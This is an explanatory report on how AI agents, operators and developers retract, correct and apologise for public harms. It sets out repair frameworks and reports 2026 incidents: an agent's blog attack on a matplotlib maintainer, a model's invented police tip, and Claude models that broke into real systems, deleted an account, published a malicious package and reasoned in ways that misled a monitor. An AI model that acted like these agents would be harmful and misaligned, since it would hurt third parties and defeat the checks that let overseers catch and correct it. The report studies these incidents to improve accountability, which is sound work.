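# How AI agents retract, correct and apologise for public harm they have caused

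## What counts as repairing a public harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code, rather than only answering questions. Agents book travel, write and install software, send messages and publish text, often in long series of steps that nobody checks individually. They may harm people by falsely accusing someone in public, filing a false report with an authority or damaging a stranger's computer system, for example. Repair, also called remediation, is everything that the agent or anyone else does afterwards to end the harm, disclose it, put it right or answer for it.

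Most work on agent safety concerns prevention. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, call dealing with the aftermath of harm a neglected challenge. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents by what went wrong between people and AI systems. In 42 of them, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain any meaningful remedy. This figure doesn't show how often repair fails in general, because the incidents come from databases that hold only cases that became public.

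### Who stands behind an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes chatbots, which deal only with their users, from agents, which deal directly with the world, for instance by using a flight-booking site. It also distinguishes an agent from its instances. One model can run for many users at once, and each running copy has its own tools, memory and history. The agent that did the harm is normally one of these instances, and another instance of the same model may have no record of the harm.

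Three parties are involved besides the instance. The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it instructions. The platform is the service through which the action reaches other people, such as a social network, an email provider or a bank.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies similar categories from the European Union's AI Act to recorded incidents. A "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. These categories match "developer" and "operator" only loosely. Someone who runs an agent at home as a hobby is an operator, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A firm that builds a product on another company's model can be the provider of that product without being the model's developer.

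Several firms may sit between the developer and the final user, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that none of them has a complete picture of the system. This complicates repair, because the developer can change the model but may never have seen the harmful post, while the platform can remove the post without knowing why the agent wrote it. The agent itself cannot owe anything because, as Chan and colleagues note, agents are not legal entities. They propose ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate ties a car to a driver.

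A harm is public when it falls on people outside the conversation and comes from something the agent released or did in the world. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts the recipient of an agent's email, the audience of its posts and the holder of an account it changes as affected people. If an agent wipes its own user's photographs, the harm is not public. One agent did public harm by publishing an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library. Another, in Wang and colleagues' collection, removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing a booking system, then reported that it could not restore the place. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people.

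### Seven acts of repair

An invented case helps to distinguish the acts. A consumer newsletter runs an agent that reads court records and posts warnings about dishonest traders. One morning the agent confuses Ruth Amsel, a bookkeeper, with a defendant who has a similar name, and posts that she defrauded her clients. It also adds her to the newsletter's internal blocklist, so the newsletter's software cancels an advertisement she had paid for. By evening two websites and a forum have copied the accusation, and her largest client has dropped her.

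Seven acts could follow a public harm: stopping, disclosing, retracting or correcting, undoing, giving redress, apologising and preventing a repeat. All have close counterparts in the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005), which concern victims of grave human rights abuses. Amsel's case is far less serious, but the list is useful because it separates an apology, a payment and a public statement of the truth.

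**Stopping.** The agent must post nothing more about Amsel and cancel whatever it has queued. It can do this itself, the operator can shut it down or withdraw its passwords, or the platform can suspend its account. The agent's own promise to stop is probably the weakest of these. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers put pressure on live agents, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it because it could not mute the channel. Operators can also fail to stop an agent. Wang and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone while an agent deleted her email. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 messages.

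Disclosure means telling the operator, the developer, the authorities or the people harmed what happened. An agent with a log of its actions is well placed to do part of this. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and in 152 of the 695 incidents an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. Amsel may well know about the mistake before anyone at the newsletter does. The developer sees least, because it may monitor the model without being able to see how the agent's actions affect third parties. Under the UN General Assembly's principles, the truth should be made public only to the extent that this does the victim no further harm. A prominent notice that names Amsel could spread the accusation to people who had never heard it.

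**Retracting or correcting.** A retraction withdraws a statement with a public notice. A correction replaces a false statement with a true one and says that the text has changed. Deleting the post without notice is neither. The agent can retract its own post while it still has the account, and so can the operator; the platform can remove or label the post. None of them controls the two websites or the forum. Automated copies are even harder to remove permanently. Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the false result reappeared three days after it was removed.

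**Undoing** a harm means putting things back as they were. The agent can take Amsel off the blocklist if it has access. If an action can't be reversed, a compensating action may cancel its effect, as a refund does after a charge. Outside institutions hold some of these powers. For example, banks can void fraudulent payments and social networks can take content down.

**Giving redress.** Redress is money or another benefit for the person harmed. In Amsel's case, it might be payment for the income she lost with her client. An agent cannot legally owe redress, and at most could pay out an operator's money with the operator's permission, so the duty falls to the operator, the developer or an insurer. Redress is also rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents with AI systems of all kinds and found that the responsible party made a public statement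 in 51% of them and provided money or other material redress in 6%. A language model did most of the sorting, with 87% accuracy against human coders, and press reports miss private settlements, but neither weakness seems large enough to explain the gap.

**Apologising.** *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) defines an apology as something an offender does about an offence to seek reconciliation with the person offended. It lists twelve components, including taking responsibility, explaining, expressing regret, resolving to reform, offering repair, and "demonstration", which means keeping the promises to reform and repair. An agent can produce all the words, but demonstration is harder because the agent cannot commit the newsletter to checking names in future. The operator and the developer can also apologise, each for its own part.

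**Preventing a repeat.** An agent can do some of this itself. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for an incident after an agent uses a tool. If it finds one, the agent contains the damage, restores a safe state and abandons the original task, then writes a rule that blocks similar plans later. Across three types of agent, the system detected over 90% of incidents, and both the clean-up and the new rules succeeded more than 95% of the time. In the paper's worked example, the agent deletes a copy of a sensitive file from an unprotected folder. Damage to a person's reputation is harder to clean up. In Amsel's case, the operator could also require a human to approve every post that names a person, and the developer could train the model to check identities more carefully.

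### Which effects can be reversed

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if some second action *a*⁻¹ exists such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. Many actions cannot be reversed in this sense. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that payments, messages and records in other people's systems often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. A further step can offset some actions without fully reversing them, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification.

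Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn this into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They say exact restoration requires that there is a full record of the earlier state, that the party restoring it can write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Amsel's case sorts roughly like this:

| Effect | Class | What repair can achieve |
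|---|---|---|
| Entry on the internal blocklist | R1, restorable | Removing the entry restores the list |
| Cancelled advertisement | R2, compensable | A refund or a free rerun, at a known cost |
| Copies on other sites | R3, hard to recover | Each site's owner has to agree to act |
| Departed client | R3, hard to recover | Only the client can decide to come back |
| What readers of the post now believe | R4, irreversible | A correction may change some minds; nothing unsends the post |

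The post fails the third condition as soon as one stranger reads it, so Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored message. People will reasonably classify some cases differently. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools in their registry with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the remaining tools were rated harder to reverse.

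### What repair is not

A model that catches a mistake in its own draft has prevented a harm, and nobody is owed anything. Repairing a mistake after release is also technically different. An operator can always roll back an agent's internal state, which is data, by cutting off the end of the agent's working text, but the state of the world can be rolled back only partly. Rolling back the agent after a release can even be dangerous. If the newsletter restores its agent to a state saved before the post, the accusation stays online, and the agent loses its record of having made it and may post it again. *Always-On Agents* describes this failure, in which a restarted agent repeats irreversible actions.

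Developers, not agents, retrain or withdraw models, and doing so can at most stop the harm and prevent a repeat. Amsel gains nothing from a better model next month if the forum thread is still there. But developers seem more willing to change products than to pay people. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents and found design changes in 112 and redress in 65.

### Each repair is a new action

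The main difficulty is that an agent repairs a harm by the same means it used to cause it. A retraction is another post, an apology by email is another unrequested message to a stranger, and undoing a change means changing someone's data again, possibly based on the same misreading of the facts.

Suppose the agent restores yesterday's copy of the blocklist. Amsel's name disappears, and so does an entry that an editor added at noon. Waghmare and Sufi produced this effect with text files. Whenever someone else had edited the file after the agent, restoring the saved version destroyed that person's work. A more careful method, which tried to merge the two sets of changes, kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph and made no change if both edits touched the same line.

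An agent can also repair too much. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent had published the names of six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, the agent apologised and offered to remove that researcher's name, which was a proportionate remedy. The researcher, who was testing the agent, rejected this and each later offer as insufficient. The agent then deleted its records of all six people, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering uninvolved users. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that the agent "conflates remediation with obedience". Because the original complaint was justified, it is not clear that a rule to ignore manipulative demands would have helped. Li and colleagues list avoiding "side harms" among the qualities by which people judge a repair.

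Experiments can partly settle whether developers can train agents to repair harm better. Developers might use a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score another model's outputs or plans. They might also use confessions, which are separate reports in which a model says whether it broke its instructions, and which training rewards only for honesty. Sincerity is harder to assess. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents could apologise to a partner, compensate it and then defect again, and the experiments did not establish whether the agents felt any remorse. It also matters who decides on a repair, because copies of the harmful material may spread while a human approves every step, but an agent acting alone may make things worse. Operators and developers also have to ask whether an apology or a correction will reduce their legal liability or serve as evidence against them.

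## What have agents and their makers done after real incidents?

Three episodes from 2026 are documented well enough to show what happened after the harm. In February an anonymous operator's agent attacked a volunteer programmer in a blog post and then apologised. The other two episodes, a false tip to police and a set of computer intrusions, involved Anthropic's Claude models and came out of the company's own tests, so Anthropic was both developer and operator. It had transcripts of what its models had done, but it overlooked the false tip for ten weeks and the earliest intrusion for about seven months.

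### An attack, an apology and six more days

The agent in the February case called itself MJ Rathbun. It proposed a change to matplotlib's code, which Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh documented the aftermath in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog.

Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Shambaugh used it to work out a timeline. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period. The code request and the apology also fell within the 59 hours, so the apology came at most 51 hours after the attack.

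The agent's conduct only partly matched its apology. It made no further attacks, but it left the original attack online. It could almost certainly have removed or changed the post, since it had published the post without help and kept adding to the same blog. A reader who found the attack through a search engine might never have seen the apology.

Deleting the post would also have removed part of the public record of the event. Shambaugh wanted that record to survive, and later asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account. The agent could easily have added a notice at the top of the post retracting the attack, which would have kept the record and warned readers.

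The agent also kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about its experiences. In a later comment on GitHub, it disputed the argument that its operator was responsible for its behaviour, and wrote that it could "only operate within the parameters I was given". This is hard to reconcile with taking responsibility, which Harland and colleagues list as a component of an apology. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against reading much into it. The agent described guidance from its operator, but also said that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

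The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous, and The Shamblog published extracts from the statement. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published. They supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

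The operator says their only response to the agent's report that people were reacting badly was "you should act more professional". This advice was about tone and didn't ask the agent to withdraw the post or contact Shambaugh. It isn't clear whether the remark came before the apology. If it did, the agent may have apologised because its operator had told it to behave better, rather than because it had assessed the harm for itself.

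In a later comment, the agent quotes different guidance, which was to work out issues with maintainers and not waste tokens on arguing (tokens are the units of text used to bill for a model's use). The operator may have said this on another occasion, or the agent may have made it up. Outsiders can't check because they have no logs other than the agent's GitHub activity.

The operator also apologised, though Shambaugh called the apology "half-hearted". The disclosures that came with it were probably more useful to him. The operator explained the technical set-up and released the file of instructions that defined the agent's personality, which included the line "Don't stand down". The operator also revealed that the agent had switched between models from several companies. No single company could see everything it did, so none was well placed to notice the attack, let alone repair the harm.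 The operator did not say in the statement why they had kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

Shambaugh gave odds on who was behind the attack:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's instruction or approval
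- 20% that the operator directed it, or saw it happening and approved
- 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI

Much of his evidence about whether a human directed the attack comes from the aftermath. A troll would have been unlikely to apologise and then leave people alone, and the attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no human was paying attention. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and waiting six days to come forward doesn't look like remorse over an accident. These estimates come from the person the agent attacked, though he sets out the evidence against his favoured explanation at some length. If a human did direct the attack, a human may also have directed the apology, in which case it tells us little about how agents behave.

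Shambaugh did most of the effective repair himself. He spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply, so that anyone who found the agent's account could also find his. He thinks this worked, "for now", and partly credits his preparation. He already knew how such agents operated, and long before the attack he had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists and frozen his credit reports. He expects the next targets to be less prepared. Despite his efforts, Ars Technica spread a new falsehood about him when it covered the story. It published quotations that an AI tool had invented, and had to retract the article.

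### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, at about 11:30 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out sending forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page had no description of a suspect.

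Nobody acted on the tip for 72 days. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew it existed until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. So if the model ever flagged what it had done, the warning reached no one.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was nine days after the discovery and 81 days after the tip. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) publicly described this case and others in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some of these sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It named none of the organisations,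 partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police confirmed the story by searching the website's records after Anthropic's call. They found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded. In a statement, they referred to "real victims, grieving families" and said that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

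Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". That seems accurate for the murder tip, but it was a spam filter that stopped the tip. Neither the model nor Anthropic did anything to contain it while it could still have misled someone. If it had reached a detective in July, the police could have had a false lead in their file for eleven weeks. Anthropic's message in October served as a retraction, since it told the recipient that the statement was false, but by then there was nothing left to undo.

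Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, and better monitoring might have shortened that. It then took nine days to tell the police, a delay that was a matter of procedure. In July, it sent its first notices within three days of finding that its models had broken into other organisations' computers.

Anthropic mostly tried to prevent a repeat. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", and said it was changing its training. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, questioned whether the company's new blocking tool would work.

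It is also unclear whether the change in training addresses this failure. Anthropic described most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. The murder tip doesn't fit that description very well, because the instructions allowed the model to send forms. The model invented evidence and sent it to real people, which it could still do after learning to respect every restriction it meets.

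### What the models did once they had broken in

The remaining episode began with security tests. Anthropic sets its models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. In four cases, a configuration error gave a model internet access that it had been told it didn't have, and the model got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these cases on 30 July. On 9 September Anthropic added the fourth and published a much longer assessment of how the models had behaved. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so each model had plenty of time to reconsider.

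Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. Each time, it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, deleted a user's account, and stopped only when it lost access.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. It made no attempt to withdraw the package and was preparing another when its session ran out of time. PyPI's security systems had removed the first package within an hour.

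An internal research model did break off its attack, without prompting, after it saw the name of a real company and concluded that the company was outside the exercise. This is the closest any of the four models came to repair, but stopping is only the first of the seven acts. Anthropic describes no attempt by the model to remove the software it had planted on the company's system or to tell the company what had happened.

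The model may also have backed off by chance. Anthropic restarted it many times from the moment it recognised the company, letting it take up to ten further actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. When the researchers added a sentence to its reasoning saying that the company was real, it backed off every time.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an exercise. It had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and was quitting because it could no longer complete the task, not because of second thoughts about the damage. The command for giving up didn't work because of another configuration error, and the model looked elsewhere and broke into a third party's machine. The model raised the possibility that it was attacking someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1% of its passages of reasoning.

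A working way to end the task might still have prevented that harm. Anthropic tested this on the research model, which had also lost its target partway through. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of losing the target.

Anthropic reports that none of the models tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. Neither of its accounts describes a model alerting a victim, and the two organisations it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. The models carried on with the task, and nobody was reading the complete record they left. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, but it has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the same incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

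### What the models admitted when asked

Anthropic also tested what the models would have said if someone had interrupted them. The researchers cut a transcript off partway and inserted a question from a human. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. In one answer it listed things it should not have done, including a deletion that had probably removed a real user's record. A victim would need this kind of information to repair the damage, and the model gave it after two questions.

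Mythos 5 was much less forthcoming. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world, but almost none did by the time it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

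Anthropic warns that the wording of the questions affected the answers, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The differences between conditions are more informative. Mythos 5 gave its most candid answers before it had done most of the damage, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on an agent's own report of what it has done.

Its reasoning also misled the software that Anthropic uses to look for misconduct in finished transcripts. This monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's repeated claim that everything around it was simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A model can therefore make its harm hard to detect by describing it wrongly, even if it hides nothing.

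Telling Mythos 5 to stay within its task had only a brief effect. A reminder that other systems were off limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time three turns later. This is a reason for operators to stop a harm by cutting off access rather than relying on an instruction.

### How the victims found out

Anthropic began looking for such incidents because its competitor OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 23 July Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 of its test runs and suspended its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, on 27 July. When it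 published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations.

The response that week was quick, but it is less impressive as a system of disclosure, since the organisations learned of the break-ins only because OpenAI had admitted to a different break-in.

The July review also missed a case because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to search the transcripts overlooked some runs that had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, and found the January Opus 4.6 incident among the missed runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. By September it had notified all the affected parties.

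The murder tip was in Anthropic's logs throughout this period. Its discovery later in September doesn't contradict the scan's result, because Anthropic considers the tip far less severe than a break-in. But a developer that searches its records for one kind of harm can easily miss other kinds.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. By the company's account, the models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it, "arguably reasonably". The company was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped by itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) immediately repeated the explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner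 had left the environment connected to the internet.

By September the company no longer thought this was enough. The configuration error was still the immediate cause, but Anthropic now also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

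Anthropic's evidence for bias came from showing each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that it was dealing with a real system in about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real. Both models could evidently recognise a real system when no task depended on the answer.

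In a further experiment, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real just as Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route entirely only when told outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. If the July explanation had been complete, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have changed the model's behaviour more.

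Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real. More proof of this did not change its behaviour, but signs that it lacked permission did. In Anthropic's replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. That rate fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the human instructions forbade access.

Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements when it described what they believed, and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The victims needed to hear within days, and the analysis took weeks. But the company could have announced the break-ins in July and left the cause open. Instead it offered, with caveats, the explanation that reflected better on its models.

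Anthropic is considerably more critical of itself in the September account. It disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that lacked some training meant to teach the model to accept failure and respect limits. Employees had found this version more usable. Anthropic now says that leaving the training out was a mistake and probably made the model's behaviour worse. A day after publication, it also corrected the text, adding a dated note with the earlier wording and the right one. One of the corrections was that the research model had got into one outside system, not several.

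This amounts to taking responsibility in some detail, though neither account contains an apology to the organisations or mentions compensation. Most of the practical effort went into changing the models and the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a new classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulated test and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

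### The episodes compared

Times in the table run from the harmful act.

| Episode | Who noticed | Who disclosed, and after how long | What was undone | Who apologised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's attack | Shambaugh | Shambaugh, the same day; the operator, after six days | Nothing by the agent, which left the attack online | The agent, within 51 hours; the operator, later and half-heartedly in Shambaugh's view |
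| False police tip | Anthropic, after 72 days | Anthropic, to the police after 81 days and to the public after 83 | Nothing; the police site had already marked the tip as spam | Nobody, in the reported statements |
| Three break-ins disclosed in July | Anthropic; PyPI's systems caught the package separately | Anthropic, about three to four months after the earliest | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic began remediation with two organisations | Nobody, in Anthropic's accounts |
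| Fourth break-in, from January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, to the public after more than seven months | No reversal reported | Nobody, in Anthropic's account |

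## Do corrections reach the people who were misled?

MJ Rathbun's blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh stayed online after the agent apologised for it. Deleting the post would have spared later readers, but most people who had already read it would not have known, since few go back to check whether a blog post is still there. Copies on other sites would have stayed up, search engines might have kept showing an extract, and an AI system that had already read the text could have repeated it to people who never saw the original.

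How much a correction achieves depends on how many of the misled people it reaches and how many of those it persuades. Suppose a false post misleads 100,000 people, and a correction reaches 20% of them and persuades half of those it reaches. That leaves 90,000 people misled. If better wording persuaded everyone who saw the correction, 80,000 would still be misled, while reaching all 100,000 with the original wording would leave 50,000. A faster correction also helps, because fewer people have been misled when it comes out. If the post had misled only 50,000 people by then, and the correction stopped it from misleading any more, the same rates of reach and persuasion would leave 45,000 misled.

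### How far a correction changes minds

People often go on relying on a claim after a clear and credible retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, and later read that this was wrong. When asked why the fire spread so quickly, they often still mention the flammable materials. One explanation, described in *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), is that a retraction leaves a gap in the story and people prefer a complete wrong account to an incomplete right one. Giving them another cause, such as arson, fills the gap and can eliminate the effect.

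In the invented case, a newsletter's agent accused Ruth Amsel, a bookkeeper, of fraud. A correction explaining that the agent confused her with a defendant who has a similar name is probably stronger than one that says only "Ms Amsel did not defraud her clients."

Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction vary a lot. Researchers usually report *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, put the effect of corrections at 1.14 to 1.33, but the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 after correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation of −0.05 that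 only just reached statistical significance. In a single experiment with 876 people, *Enhancing misinformation correction* recorded an average opinion that rose from 4.08 to 4.82 after a piece of misinformation and fell to 4.62 after a retraction, which reversed only about a quarter of the shift.

Psychologists have also argued over whether corrections of scientific misinformation work at all. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín reported an average effect of 0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined two different measures: how much a correction helps compared with misinformation alone, and how far people who have read both remain from people who never saw the misinformation. The meta-analysis had given the second measure a minus sign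 and averaged it with the first, so a correction that worked but didn't fully undo the misinformation's effect could score zero.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both things. They also reported a separate effect of 0.39 for corrections and said they had never suggested that corrections had no effect. That figure may be somewhat high, since they found signs that researchers leave failed corrections unpublished. The two sides disagree much more about statistics than about what happens to readers, whose beliefs move part of the way back after a correction.

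Accusations against an individual may be easier to correct than explanations of events. Mickelberg and colleagues gave participants 27 statements about a man called John, including an accusation such as having an affair with his best friend's wife, and later retracted the accusation for some participants. The retracted accusation still damaged John's reputation in one of three experiments, each using a different accusation, and had no detectable effect in the other two. Earlier studies found a lasting effect when the claim fitted people's prejudices, as with a false allegation against a politician from the opposing party. Most readers don't know Amsel, which should help her, but a newsletter that warns about dishonest traders has primed its readers to believe accusations against anyone it names.

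### Notes on social media posts

In these experiments, everyone in the correction group saw the correction, often within minutes. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, has no such guarantee. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023, of which 6,757 received a displayed note. They compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had spread in a similar way but whose proposed notes never appeared. Notes cut reposts by 46.1% from the moment they appeared, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened. The results by speed were:

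| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a fast note may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. But a larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), is consistent with that pattern. It examined 237,677 posts and estimated that notes reduced later reposts by 62%. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours on average.

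Most proposed notes never appear. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that X showed no note on 91% of posts where someone had proposed one. For health topics, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes never gathered enough votes for a verdict. Among health notes that did get one, *Better with Experience* (2026) measured a median wait of six to seven hours for the first note and a similar wait from then until the verdict. X has accepted AI-written notes since July 2025, which could shorten the first wait, but the second depends on how quickly people vote.

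These studies measure reposts and views, so they mostly show that notes protect later readers. They can't show whether anyone who read the post before the note appeared ever learned that it was false. Public correction doesn't seem to reduce how often the corrected users post misleading content. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) is based on 57,935 corrected posts.

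None of this research directly compares a correction in the original channel with one elsewhere. The argument for using the original channel is reach, since a newsletter's subscribers are more likely to see a correction in the newsletter than on a separate corrections page. An agent that sent a false claim by email can do even better by sending the correction to exactly the people who received the claim. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021) proposes that only people who have already seen a false claim should pass on the correction, so that the correction doesn't introduce the claim to new readers.

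### AI models that repeat withdrawn papers

Scientific journals have been retracting papers for decades, so retracted papers are a good test of whether AI models learn of a withdrawal. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, without internet access, on 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models were shown each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted. They wrongly answered no for 82%, 84% and 88% of the papers, and would presumably do worse on less well-known ones.

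When a model did recognise a retraction, it usually got the details wrong. Asked about a paper on superconductivity, Google's Gemma 3 reported issues with "data fabrication". The part of the journal's notice that Thelwall quotes makes a different charge, that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. The models rarely called a sound paper retracted, but in one such case a model invented an editorial notice accusing the paper's authors of plagiarism.

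The models did better on three papers in Thelwall's comparison set that turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full texts, the models answered correctly eight times out of nine. Nine answers is very few, but it makes sense that a model would detect a warning inside the text more reliably than one published separately.

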